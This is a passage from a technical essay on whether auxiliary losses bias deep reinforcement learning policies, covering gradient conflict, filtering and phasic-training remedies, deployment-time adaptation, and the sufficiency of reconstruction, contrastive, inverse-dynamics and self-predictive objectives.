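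The coverage premise fails for many supervised networks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents training procedures, in areas such as medical imaging and language processing, that produce models that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. Agents have a similar problem with goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained with a coin always at the end of the level ran to the end even when the coin was elsewhere. When reward doesn't determine which of several behaviours an agent learns, something else must. The features that are easiest for the agent to use are a plausible candidate, and auxiliary losses are designed to change those features.

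### A case in which the conclusion holds

A tabular agent has no encoder. It stores its value estimates in a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action, and would store any auxiliary predictions in a second table. The tables share no entries, so training on the auxiliary predictions can't change a value estimate. If the agent learns by Q-learning, keeps trying every action in every situation and shrinks its step size suitably, its estimates converge to the optimal ones whatever their initial values. The coverage premise still fails, since rows for situations the agent has never visited keep their initial values. But these values are the same with or without the auxiliary loss, so the loss doesn't bias behaviour in new situations either.

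The auxiliary loss is harmless here because it does nothing for the agent, not even speed up learning. Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off in their shared layer. At the optimum where each task keeps its own solution, the tasks neither interfere with nor help each other. The researchers therefore recommend limiting the layer's width so that the tasks have to share. An auxiliary loss helps an agent by changing weights that the policy depends on, and any bias in the policy would also come from those changes.

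A very large network could satisfy the capacity premise and, if reward also trains the encoder, probably the sufficiency premise. It would still be less safe than the table. Wu and colleagues prove that a harmless optimum exists, but not that training finds it, and their theorem doesn't cover inputs unlike the training data. Convergence and coverage are therefore the premises most open to doubt in large networks.

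### Whether a change that raises return is a bias

UNREAL clearly outscored plain A3C on Labyrinth. The auxiliary losses therefore reduced bias if bias means distance from the best possible policy for the reward, but introduced it if bias means a departure from the policy that A3C learns alone. Jaderberg and colleagues report that their agent often ends training with a better policy. That fits their no-bias claim if they meant errors in estimates or distance from the best policy, but not if they meant that the auxiliary losses leave the policy unchanged.

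Reserving "bias" for harmful changes fits ordinary usage, but a total score can hide a change in what a network does well. Caruana trained a network to rank pneumonia patients by risk of death, then added an extra output that learned from a different error measure. He ignored the extra output's predictions when ranking patients. Among the tenth of patients ranked safest, the death rate fell from 0.74 to 0.66 per cent. Among the safest half, it rose from 3.64 to 3.71 per cent, though this rise was not statistically significant. Caruana had expected a pattern like this because the extra measure works best where nearly all patients survive. The extra loss had shifted the main output towards the cases that this loss handles well. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many patients the hospital wants to send home.

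It is clearer, then, to call any difference from the matched agent a bias and to report separately whether it raised the return. Under this definition a new learning rate also biases the policy, so experiments need controls to trace a difference to the auxiliary loss and, if possible, to the content of its target.

### What evidence would show each kind of bias

Agents are matched if they have the same network, the same amount of experience and the same tuning effort, and differ only in the auxiliary loss. Each version also needs many runs. When Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal trained plain A2C with 32-step updates, six of ten runs stopped improving early and the others kept learning. An auxiliary loss that only kept runs from getting stuck would raise the average without changing what a successful agent does, so researchers should report individual runs as well as averages. To show that the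 loss affects only learning speed, they would need to find that one group reaches a given return sooner and that both groups finish with the same behaviour.

A stop-gradient under the auxiliary head gives a closer match, because both agents then have the head and only one lets it train the encoder. *Make the Pertinent Salient* (2024) made this comparison with a head that predicts which pixels matter for the task:

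| Task | Return with stop-gradient | Return without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cartpole Swingup | 730 | 439 |
| Cheetah Run | 619 | 376 |

Letting the gradients through reduced the agents' return by about 40 per cent, which is good evidence that it affected the final policy. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of feature shaping, because this head also helps to detect errors in the agent's other training targets.

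Caruana's shuffle test checks whether the content of the auxiliary target matters. He reassigned the extra targets at random among the training examples, which preserved their distribution but broke their connection with the main task. The benefit disappeared on all three problems he tried, so it had not come from added noise or from larger steps in the shared layer. A comparable test for an agent would have its auxiliary head predict "next" images taken from unrelated moments. If the policy changed in the same way as with the real next images, the content of those images would not be the cause.

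*What makes useful auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning* (2022) isolates the features in another way. Its agents first learned only auxiliary tasks. The encoder was then frozen, and a second network learned the main task from its features. In most comparisons this worked better than no pre-training. But on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link arm, agents that had learned to predict changes in the observation under the main task's own policy did worse than the baseline. This design may overstate the effect of auxiliary features in joint training, where reward can correct the encoder.

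Average return can't reveal a bias that leaves return unchanged. Suppose a maze has two equally short routes to the goal, and the left one is taken by 10 of 20 agents trained without the auxiliary loss and 18 of 20 trained with it. The average returns are identical, but chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in 70 such experiments. Detecting this bias requires recording where the agents go. *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analysed behaviour as well as gradients, but such studies are less common than studies of features. In its review of earlier analyses, *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (2021) describes work on the learned representation and how well it can approximate value functions.

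To test whether an auxiliary loss changes behaviour in new situations, experimenters should compare agents trained with and without it that have equal returns in training. Otherwise one group may do worse in the test simply because it has learned less. The test must also separate things that coincided in training. If the goal always stood beside a red door, the experimenter moves the goal away from the door and sees which of the two the agents approach. Some agents will differ by chance, even within a group. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) defines underspecification by the number of ways to fit the training data that give different predictions on unfamiliar data, and training with different random seeds can produce different ones. An effect of the auxiliary loss must be distinguishable from this chance variation.

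Showing that an agent pursues the auxiliary target takes the most evidence. An agent with a pixel-control loss might approach a flickering screen because the screen stands out in its features and its policy generalizes badly from them. That would be a bias in new situations, but not pursuit. The evidence for pursuit would be stronger if the agent found its way to the screen from different starting points, followed it when the experimenter moved it, and gave up reward to get there. Agents with a stop-gradient under the pixel-control head should not do this, while agents that receive pixel change as an auxiliary reward should. If the latter don't, the test can't detect pursuit.

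## When two losses share the same weights

The capacity premise holds that the shared network can serve both losses without giving up reward. To test it, look at where training on the joint loss comes to rest. The gradient for the encoder weights must be zero there:

∇L_RL + λ·∇L_aux = 0, and so ∇L_RL = −λ·∇L_aux

At a minimum of the combined loss, the reward loss can also be at its own minimum only if ∇L_RL and ∇L_aux are both zero. Otherwise, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and a small step on the reward loss alone would still reduce it. The policy head must then use features that are not the best ones for it.

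For a single weight and small λ, adding the auxiliary loss shifts the weight by about λg/h and raises the reward loss by about λ²g²/(2h), where h is the curvature of the reward loss at its minimum and g is the slope of the auxiliary loss there. In the one-weight example of Du and colleagues, h = 2 and g = 20, so λ = 0.1 gives a shift of about 1 and a rise of about 1 (the exact figures are 0.9 and 0.8). Reducing λ to 0.01 would divide the shift by about ten and the rise by about a hundred.

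The formula fails when h is close to zero, that is, when the weight can change without affecting the reward loss. Large networks probably have many such directions. The auxiliary loss can then move the weights a long way without raising the reward loss, so the capacity premise still holds. But the auxiliary loss now determines which of several equally good solutions the network reaches, which is a problem for the convergence premise.

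Reinforcement learning complicates this because its data change with the policy and some of its updates are not the gradient of any loss. Du and colleagues give Q-learning as an example of such an update. The condition still holds if we replace ∇L_RL with the average reinforcement-learning update. The shared weights then stop changing, on average, where that update and the auxiliary one cancel.

### An encoder with room for one feature

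The following example is an invented illustration. An agent observes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. It should go right if x₁ is positive and left if x₁ is negative, and x₂ has no bearing on reward. The encoder can pass on only one number,

z = x₁·cos φ + x₂·sin φ

and training sets the angle φ. At φ = 0° the encoder keeps x₁ alone, and at 90° it keeps x₂ alone. The auxiliary head has to predict x₁·cos α + x₂·sin α, with α = 60°.

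The best linear prediction of x₁ from z leaves a fraction sin²φ of its variance unexplained. For the auxiliary target the fraction is sin²(φ − α). If we use the first as the task loss, training minimises

sin²φ + λ·sin²(φ − α)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

sin 2φ + λ·sin 2(φ − α) = 0, and so tan 2φ = λ·sin 2α / (1 + λ·cos 2α)

With λ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.433/0.75 = 0.577, so φ = 15°. At that angle, the task loss has a slope of 0.5 and the auxiliary loss has a slope of −1. Multiplying the auxiliary slope by λ gives −0.5, so the two slopes cancel.

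The agent goes right when z is positive, and it is wrong whenever z and x₁ have opposite signs. All directions in the (x₁, x₂) plane are equally likely, so this happens in a fraction φ/180° of states. The last column of the table assumes that a correct choice earns |x₁| and a wrong one loses |x₁|, so mistakes matter little when x₁ is near zero.

| λ | φ | Task variance lost | States with the wrong action | Return lost |
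| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.6° | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 15° | 6.7% | 8.3% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 30° | 25% | 16.7% | 13.4% |

The mistakes are systematic because when x₁ is close to zero, the agent's choice follows x₂, which matters for the auxiliary target but not for the reward. With φ = 15°, for example, an agent that observes x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = −1 computes z = −0.07 and wrongly goes left. The score also understates the change in behaviour. Lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 cuts the lost return by a factor of 33 but the wrong actions only by a factor of 6.

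If the encoder can keep two features, the two losses no longer conflict. The policy head can recover x₁ exactly from any two different mixtures of x₁ and x₂, so the error is zero at the optimum for every λ. Wu and colleagues prove the general result that a layer with as many features as tasks has an optimum where sharing harms no task.

A completely unrelated auxiliary target can do less harm than a partly related one. A partly related target moves φ away from 0° at any λ above zero. When the target is unrelated (α = 90°), the auxiliary head needs only x₂, and the joint loss keeps φ at exactly 0° as long as λ is below 1. Above 1, the encoder switches entirely to x₂ and the agent can only guess.

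### Whether real encoders are short of room

An encoder with hundreds of outputs has far more capacity than a single feature, but there can also be many auxiliary targets. Khan shows that if T independent targets each need b bits, the shared features must carry at least T × b bits. The 400 patches of pixel control are not independent, because neighbouring patches tend to change together, so they need much less than 400 times the information of one patch.

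Measurements on trained networks agree with the direction of the effect that the theory predicts. *Disentangling Transfer and Interference in Multi-Domain Learning* (2021) studied networks trained on several domains at once and found that larger networks had less interference, though each increase in size helped less than the one before.

The training data matter as well as the targets. Wu and colleagues built two regression tasks whose ideal weights were nearly parallel (cosine 0.96). Joint training helped the target task when the two tasks' inputs varied along the same directions, but hurt it when they varied along different directions, unless the other task had many samples. Auxiliary losses often use data that the policy loss doesn't, such as UNREAL's reward-prediction batches, half of which end in a reward. An auxiliary loss whose target seems well matched might therefore still interfere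 with the policy loss, although Wu and colleagues did not test agents.

Researchers usually check whether two losses interfere by computing the cosine between their gradients, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they are opposed. *MInCo* (2025) measured this in Dreamer-type agents on a simulated walking task with visual distractions. It compared the gradients of the image reconstruction loss and the KL term, a loss on the agent's internal state that, according to the paper's analysis, pushes the features the opposite way. The cosine was positive less than half the time for Dreamer and three variants, and more than half the time for the paper's own method, which was designed to reduce the conflict. Both losses shape the representation, so the result doesn't show that either conflicts with learning from reward.

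The conflict in *ACE-SQL* (2026) is closer to one between two tasks the system has to do well. The paper trains one language model both to pick the relevant database columns and to write the query. The two tasks' gradients on the shared weights conflicted often throughout training, and simply adding them could make the model worse at both.

At any stationary point of the joint loss where the two gradients haven't vanished, their cosine is exactly −1, whether the auxiliary loss reduces the agent's return by a tenth or hardly at all. We should therefore expect opposed gradients late in training from any two losses that don't share a minimum. Measuring the damage requires comparing returns. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal speculated that interference with the policy's gradients might explain why too large a λ hurt their agents.

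### Fading out or filtering the auxiliary gradient

The simplest remedy is to reduce λ to zero during training. In the illustration, φ falls from 15° to 2.6° to 0° as λ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 to 0, provided the reward loss keeps training the encoder long enough for it to adjust. But the designer has to guess when the auxiliary loss stops helping. Also, if the reward loss has separate minima, an encoder that the auxiliary loss has led into one of them will stay there after λ reaches zero.

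Du and colleagues add the auxiliary gradient to the encoder's update only when its cosine with the main gradient is not negative. An alternative version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine when the cosine is positive. In both versions, the auxiliary part of a small enough step never raises the main loss. In their example with a single weight, θ, the rule keeps the auxiliary loss while θ rises from −20 to 0, then drops it, so θ continues to 10 instead of stopping at 5.

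The clearest test of the cosine rule in reinforcement learning used 1,000 random gridworlds. A teacher first learned each world with rewards of 5 and 10. A student then had to learn the same world with the 10s removed, so imitating the teacher was partly useful and partly misleading. After 10,000 steps, students trained on reward alone earned slightly more than 1 point on average, and students that only imitated the teacher earned 0. Adding the two losses gave about 1 point, while the cosine rule gave about 3. But when the teacher was perfect for the student's task, the rule did worse than plain addition, because noise in the gradients caused it to discard useful guidance from the teacher.

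The imitation loss in these experiments acts directly on the student's action probabilities, so it is a much stronger intervention than an auxiliary loss that only shapes features. A supervised test by Du and colleagues is closer to the auxiliary case, since each task had its own head on shared layers. The main task was to recognise handwritten digits, and the auxiliary task was to recognise the same digits rotated.

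| Rotation | Main task alone | Both losses added | Cosine rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45° | 2.15% | 2.36% | 2.10% |
| 90° | 2.17% | 2.41% | 2.26% |
| 135° | 2.11% | 2.50% | 2.37% |

The figures are error rates averaged over ten runs. At 90° the rule removed a little over half of the harm, and at 135° only a third. The differences are small, but they suggest that filtering doesn't reliably restore what the network would have learned without the second loss. In another test, on pairs of unlike image classes, the rule didn't block the unhelpful loss until about step 15,000.

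The cosine is hard to estimate because reinforcement-learning gradients are very noisy, and Du and colleagues had to average it over a long stretch of updates in their Atari experiments. The rule also blocks every step that raises the main loss now, even if that step would lead to features that lower it later. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and guess that it rarely matters in very large networks.

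Variants have since spread to language models. When the gradients conflict, *GTA* (2025) keeps only the reinforcement-learning part and drops the supervised part. ACE-SQL needs to do both of its tasks well, so it uses PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the component that opposes the other. Khan objects that such corrections work step by step and can't guarantee a solution at a given capacity. In the one-feature illustration, filtering would bring φ to 0° and give the agent the best policy, but it would worsen the auxiliary prediction. That is fine for an auxiliary loss, which is expendable, but no filter would let one feature fit both targets.

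### Separate training phases

Another approach is to stop training on the two losses at the same time. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), in *Phasic Policy Gradient*, did this with PPO, a widely used actor-critic algorithm that limits how far each update can change the action probabilities. Their method, PPG, uses one network for the policy and another for the critic. After a number of ordinary policy updates comes an auxiliary phase, in which the policy network trains on

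L_joint = L_aux + β·KL[π_old, π]

Here π_old is the policy just before the phase, and the KL divergence measures how far the new action probabilities have moved from the old ones. If an agent's probability of turning left falls from 0.8 to 0.7, the divergence is 0.8·ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2·ln(0.2/0.3), or about 0.026. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. Cobbe and colleagues used value prediction as the auxiliary loss. They gave the policy network an extra value head, and only this loss uses its output.

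On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, PPG needed less experience to learn than a well-tuned PPO in nearly every game. Some of the gain may come from training the value function more, which the separate phases also make possible. A version with a single network did almost as well. It used a stop-gradient during the policy phase, so the value loss changed the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase.

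The KL term preserves the policy only approximately. The condition from the start of this section also applies to L_joint, so at its minimum the gradient of the KL term equals −1/β times that of L_aux. The KL gradient is zero when the policy is unchanged, so the old policy can remain intact only if the gradient of L_aux is zero there too. Consistent with this, Cobbe and colleagues varied the number of policy updates between auxiliary phases from 2 to 32 and found that returns were lower when the phases were too frequent. They conjecture that each phase slightly disturbs the policy. The penalty also covers only the observations stored in the buffer, so it doesn't directly limit how the auxiliary phase changes actions on other observations.

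Later designs also trained the losses in separate phases. *DNA* (2022) has one phase each for policy learning, value learning and the transfer between them, and each phase has its own optimiser and settings. *Phasic Self-Imitative Reduction for Sparse-Reward Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022) alternates between reinforcement learning and imitation of the agent's own successes. The paper argues for alternating because weighting imitation too heavily pulls the update away from improving the policy, and because the noisy reinforcement-learning gradient needs smaller steps than the clean supervised one. Here too the second loss trains the actions directly, so the case for separation is stronger than it would be for a loss that only shapes features.

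### A robot policy with and without a stop-gradient

A stop-gradient under the auxiliary head removes the interference completely, but it also stops the auxiliary loss from improving the features. In *Wiring Matters*, An, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this trade-off in a robot policy that receives camera images and a written instruction. Its backbone, which serves as the encoder, is a two-billion-parameter vision-language model pretrained on large amounts of images and text. The policy learns by imitating demonstrations, not from reward.

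The auxiliary head predicts an affordance map, a heat map of where the gripper will next touch something relevant to the task. The labels need no manual annotation because the simulator records every contact in the demonstrations. Predicting the next contact seems well matched to the main task, since the robot must also work this out to act. An and colleagues tested each version on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks, and ran 500 trials per group.

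| Version | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No affordance head | 98.0% | 98.6% | 90.6% | 85.2% | 93.1% |
| Head, gradient reaches the backbone | 100.0% | 92.0% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 85.5% |
| Head behind a stop-gradient, best design | 98.8% | 98.4% | 96.2% | 91.4% | 96.2% |

When the affordance loss could change the backbone, success collapsed on the Goal tasks, which depend most on the instruction. An and colleagues conclude that the extra gradient damaged the link between words and objects that the backbone had learned in pretraining. The results on other tasks support this: Object tasks, which need little language, didn't suffer, and the long tasks improved slightly. In an earlier trial, Goal success fell even further, from 94 per cent to below 32.

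The comparison is weakened because the unprotected version comes from a preliminary configuration and every version was trained only once. A fall of 29 points is too large to be explained by chance variation across 500 trials, but another training run might give a noticeably different number. An agent trained from scratch on reward might also react differently, because it has no pretrained language skills to lose.

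The design that did best also has a "bridge" that feeds an intermediate feature of the affordance head into the part of the network that produces actions. The affordance loss still can't change the backbone's weights, but the policy now acts on features that this loss has trained, so the loss is no longer purely auxiliary. How much the policy relies on the bridge depends on the bridge's starting weights. When they started at zero, the bridge stayed weak, and blanking its signal in the finished policy changed almost nothing. When they started at random values, the same test in a preliminary run cut Goal success by 28 points. The best design starts from random weights and scored 96.2 per cent, while the two versions that start from zero averaged 93.6 and 93.8 per cent, barely above the policy with no head. In this study, the protected head brought a clear gain only where the policy could act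 on its features.

### Adaptation at deployment

In all of these experiments the auxiliary loss competes with a main loss that can correct the features. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation during Deployment*, took the main loss away. They first trained agents on reward and an auxiliary loss together, in the usual way. Then they put the agents into environments that looked different and offered no reward signal, and went on training with the auxiliary loss alone. At every time step the agent

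1. receives an observation,
2. takes one gradient step on the auxiliary loss, which updates the encoder and the auxiliary head,
3. passes the observation through the updated encoder and the unchanged policy head to choose its action.

The policy head keeps its weights from the end of training, so any change in how the agent responds to a given observation must come from updates to the encoder.

For control tasks, the auxiliary head had to infer which action the agent had taken between two observations. The updates raised the average return on all nine simulated tasks with randomly changed colours. On a real robot arm pushing a cube across a patterned tablecloth, the success rate rose from 64 to 88 per cent, though this was only an increase from 16 to 22 successes in 25 attempts. When Hansen and colleagues ran the updates in the simulated environments where the agents had trained, returns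 barely changed. They suggest that the agents had nothing left to learn from the auxiliary loss there.

The same method failed badly in a 3D maze where agents collect some objects and avoid others. Hansen and colleagues compared the action-inference loss with a loss for predicting how far an image has been rotated. A random agent scores about −870.

| Maze | Action inference, no updates | Action inference, updates | Rotation, no updates | Rotation, updates |
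| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training maze | 585 | −416 | 729 | 681 |
| New walls | −302 | −428 | −206 | −74 |
| New floor | −47 | −530 | −294 | −209 |
| New ceiling | 166 | −508 | 128 | 281 |
| New lighting | 239 | −460 | −84 | 312 |

The updates helped in every new maze when they used the rotation loss, but hurt in every maze when they used action inference. With action inference, return fell by about a thousand points even in the training maze, where the environment had not changed. The averages are over ten seeds and have wide margins of error, but this drop is more than three times its combined standard error.

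Action inference had done no visible harm while reward was also training the encoder. Agents trained with both scored 585 in the training maze and agents trained on reward alone scored 371, but the difference was within the margins of error. Hansen and colleagues think the features from action inference were too weakly related to the navigation task. The condition at the joint minimum offers a more specific explanation, which they did not test. If the two gradients are non-zero and cancel when training ends, then once the reward loss is removed, only the auxiliary gradient acts on the encoder, which starts to move in the direction that raises the reward loss fastest. In the two-number illustration, φ would drift from 15° to 60° and the share of wrong actions would rise from 8 to 33 per cent. If both gradients are close to zero, as they may have been with the rotation loss, removing the reward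 loss changes little.

This experiment is the most direct evidence here that an auxiliary loss can change a policy through the encoder alone, since the same trained agent behaved very differently depending on whether the updates were on. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary joint training, where training on reward counteracts it. The experiment is not evidence that the agents pursued the auxiliary target, because the updates did not reward them for choosing actions that would be easier to infer.

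## What reconstruction, contrastive and predictive losses keep and discard

In Hansen and colleagues' maze, updates on action inference ruined the agents' performance, while updates on image rotation mostly improved it. Different losses make an encoder keep different information, so the sufficiency premise, that the features keep everything the best policy needs, can depend on the choice of loss.

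In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) define two kinds of sufficiency. An encoder aliases two situations if it gives both the same features. Features are π*-sufficient if the encoder aliases only situations in which the optimal policy acts the same way. They are Q*-sufficient if the aliased situations also have the same optimal value for every action.

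The stricter version matters because an agent has to learn its policy as well as represent it. Suppose a junction leads to two corridors. The best action in both is to go forward, but the left corridor is worth 9 and the right one 2. If the encoder represents both corridors identically, a policy head can still represent the best policy, which is to turn left and then go forward. But the critic gives both corridors the same value, so Q-learning assigns the two turns equal values. On Q*-sufficient features, Q-learning converges to the best policy, according to a 2006 proof that Rakelly and colleagues cite.

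### Reconstruction

A reconstruction loss trains the encoder f and a decoder D to reproduce the observation o from its features z = f(o):

L_rec = ‖D(z) − o‖²

The double bars stand for the squared error summed over all pixels. SAC+AE pairs this loss with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy actor-critic algorithm that also favours varied actions. Li, Shang and colleagues (2022) write in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?* that the agent takes one SAC step and one reconstruction step on every batch.

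A squared-error reconstruction loss weights every pixel equally, so the loss from omitting an object depends on its area and contrast, not on its relevance to reward. In an 84 by 84 image with brightness from 0 to 1, leaving out a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels on a black background adds about 4 × 1² = 4 to the loss. Leaving out a faint flicker that shifts every pixel by 0.05 adds 7,056 × 0.05² = 17.6. If the encoder can keep only one of them, keeping the flicker gives the lower loss, even if the whole game is about hitting the ball.

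An encoder with enough capacity can keep both the relevant and the irrelevant parts of an image. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that features that allow perfect reconstruction would be sufficient, but features that allow only imperfect reconstruction might not be. *Make the Pertinent Salient* describes reconstruction as a rich learning signal, but only when irrelevant content doesn't drown out the relevant part of the image. Irrelevant content may have been the problem on Labyrinth, where agents with a reconstruction loss ended up scoring lower than plain A3C.

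A common variant predicts the next observation from the current features and the action:

L_next = ‖D(z_t, a_t) − o_{t+1}‖²

With a predictive loss, the encoder has to keep whatever determines how the picture will change, such as a ball's speed. It can drop noise that no model could predict.

### Contrastive matching of two views

CURL (Contrastive Unsupervised Representations for Reinforcement Learning) takes two random crops of each image in a batch. One crop passes through the encoder and gives a query q. The other passes through a slowly updated copy of the encoder and gives a key k. The loss, InfoNCE, turns the search for the matching key into a classification problem:

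L_con = −ln [exp(s(q, k₊)) / Σ_j exp(s(q, k_j))]

Here k₊ is the key from the same image as the query q, and the sum runs over all keys in the batch. The score is s(q, k) = qᵀWk, where W is a learned matrix. The table shows the loss for one query in a batch of four images.

| Case | Score of the match | Other scores | Probability of the match | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The features single out the image | 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
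| Another image has the same features | 3 | 3, 0, 0 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| All images have the same features | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The non-matching images keep the features from collapsing, because a classifier given identical features for every image could do no better than chance. They also limit how much the encoder has to keep. Li and colleagues used batches of 512 images, which nine bits are enough to tell apart. Once the features identify every image in the batch, the loss is close to zero and yields almost no gradient, whether or not the features include the ball. The crops also shift the picture by a few pixels, so the loss discourages features that record exact positions in the frame.

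The information an encoder can discard under a contrastive loss depends on how the designer pairs the images. Suppose the game draws a new random background at every step. If the loss pairs two crops of the same frame, the encoder can match them using only the background they share. Encoding the background doesn't help match successive frames, so a loss that pairs those lets the encoder discard it.

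### Inverse dynamics

Action inference is usually called inverse dynamics, and its loss is

L_inv = −ln p(a_t | z_t, z_{t+1})

The encoder processes the observations before and after the action separately, and the head receives both sets of features. The features have to include whatever the action visibly changes, such as the position of the agent's arm, but they can leave out anything that would have happened regardless of the action. Leaving these things out is useful when clouds drift across the background, but it can be dangerous in traffic. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car at a stoplight. The car doesn't control the colour of the light, so its features may not include it, and the car may drive through a red light.

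### Latent self-prediction and collapse

When observations are images, several methods predict the next features instead of the next image, as *Improving Reinforcement Learning Efficiency with Auxiliary Tasks in Non-Visual Environments* (2023) notes. SPR (Self-Predictive Representations) is the best-known example. Starting from the current features, a predictor F estimates the next ones, ẑ_{t+1} = F(z_t, a_t). It then applies itself to its own output, usually for five steps. SPR compares the predicted and actual features by cosine similarity. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Observation-Grounded Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning for Visual Continuous Control*, use a squared error instead:

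L_self = Σ_k ‖ẑ_{t+k} − sg(z′_{t+k})‖²

The targets z′ come from an older copy of the encoder, and sg marks a stop-gradient. Self-prediction favours features that make the future easy to predict, so the encoder can discard random noise. But the formula also allows the encoder to give every observation the same features, which would make prediction perfect and the loss zero.

Whether training reaches that solution depends on the gradients. Without the stop-gradient, shrinking all features by 10 per cent while keeping a linear predictor fixed would multiply the loss by 0.81, so the gradient would always push the features partly towards zero. The stop-gradient treats the targets as fixed. If the predictor is also optimal for the current features, its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions, and shrinking the features slightly no longer reduces the loss.

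Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024), in *When does Self-Prediction help?*, show this in a linear model with a fixed policy. Let Φ be a matrix with one row of k features for each state, and let P hold the probabilities of moving from each state to every other under the policy. If the predictor adapts much faster than the encoder, then up to a constant factor

F = (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ΦᵀPΦ

dΦ/dt = (I − Φ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹Φᵀ)·PΦ·Fᵀ

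PΦ contains the average next features. The bracket subtracts the part of them that a linear predictor can account for, leaving a remainder orthogonal to every column of Φ. Therefore Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = 0, and ΦᵀΦ stays constant throughout training. The columns can rotate together, but their lengths and the angles between them can't change. If the k features start linearly independent, they remain so, and at most one of them can become constant across states.

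*Understanding Self-predictive Learning For Reinforcement Learning* identifies the same two conditions, a fast predictor and a stop-gradient on the target, as crucial to preventing collapse. Deep networks only approximate these conditions, so the result explains how collapse can be avoided but doesn't guarantee that it will be. Even without collapse, the features may be insufficient, since k independent features could all describe the scenery.

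### Which objectives can lose what the policy needs

Rakelly and colleagues describe each family of losses by the mutual information it increases, so that the comparison does not depend on the details of any one network. Mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the amount by which knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X. They then ask whether every set of features that maximises a given objective is Q*-sufficient.

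| Objective | Quantity maximised | Typical loss | Always sufficient? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward information | I(Z_{t+1}; Z_t, A_t) | Contrastive matching of successive observations, given the action | Yes |
| State-only information | I(Z_{t+k}; Z_t) | Contrastive matching of observations k steps apart, without the action | No |
| Inverse information | I(A_t; Z_{t+k}), given Z_t | Inverse dynamics | No |

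The intuition for the forward result is that if the features and the action predict everything predictable about the future, they also predict future rewards, and so determine the value of each action. The proof assumes that the data cover every state, training maximizes the objective exactly, and reward depends only on the state. If reward depends directly on the action, features that maximize forward information can still lack information the policy needs.

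CURL, which matches two crops of one observation, doesn't fit any of these three objectives. SPR resembles forward information, but the proof doesn't apply to it. Forward information equals H(Z_{t+1}) − H(Z_{t+1}|Z_t, A_t), so it rewards features for being varied as well as predictable. A self-prediction loss like SPR's directly reduces only the second term, which measures how unpredictable the next features are given the current features and action.

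Inverse information fails in catcher, a simple video game in which the agent moves a paddle left or right to catch falling fruit. An encoder that keeps only the paddle's position is a perfect solution to this objective. If the paddle moved from column 4 to column 5, the action must have been "right", and adding the fruit's position can't improve that prediction. But the policy head then receives the same features wherever the fruit is. If the fruit is equally likely to fall in any of five columns, the agent can't catch more than one in five on average.

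Adding a reward-prediction loss doesn't solve the problem. While the fruit is in the air, the immediate reward is zero regardless of the fruit's position, so the head can predict the reward correctly without encoding that position. Rakelly and colleagues prove the general point with a small environment in which two aliased states have the same immediate reward but require different actions. The best policy on the aliased features earns 0.5 instead of 1.0. This is consistent with Echchahed and Castro's view that reward prediction works better alongside a model of how the features change.

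State-only information fails for a different reason, which is easy to show by calculation in a second environment with four states and two actions. The data come from an agent that picks its actions at random. From s₀ or s₃ the agent moves to s₁ or s₂, and from there it moves back to s₀ or s₃. Only s₂ gives reward. The action that takes the agent from s₀ to s₂ takes it from s₃ to s₁, so the best policy has to act differently in s₀ and s₃.

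| Features | State-only information | Forward information | Return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four states distinct | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1.0 |
| s₀ and s₃ aliased | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.5 |

With four distinct states, the next state has 2 bits of uncertainty, and knowing the current state removes 1 bit. Aliasing s₀ and s₃ lowers the total uncertainty to 1.5 bits. It also lowers the uncertainty that remains given the current state to 0.5 bits, because moving from s₁ or s₂ now always leads to the same features. The difference is still 1 bit, so the state-only objective is the same for both encoders. When the objective also includes the action, aliasing lowers it by 1 bit.

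### The catcher experiment

Rakelly and colleagues tested whether neural networks make these mistakes. They collected 50,000 steps of random play in catcher and trained one encoder on each objective. Then they froze the encoders and trained SAC agents on the features, with five runs per condition. Agents with inverse-dynamics features learned more slowly and levelled off at a lower return. A decoder trained to locate the fruit from these features made large errors. The features were still insufficient when the data came from an optimal policy instead of random play.

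In a second version of the game, the paddle was a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. A single action opens or closes it, so its current state gives no information about its next one unless the action is known. With state-only features, a decoder predicted the gripper's state no better than chance. The agents could move under the fruit, but then had to open or close the gripper at random. In both games, forward information worked at least as well as learning the features from reward alone.

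The inverse-dynamics failure was partly a product of the experiment's design. An encoder can predict actions perfectly with or without information about the fruit, so Rakelly and colleagues added a penalty on the amount of information in the features, tuned so that action prediction did not get worse. An encoder trained without this penalty might retain more. State-only matching lost information about the gripper without any penalty, so it is stronger evidence of what can happen in practice.

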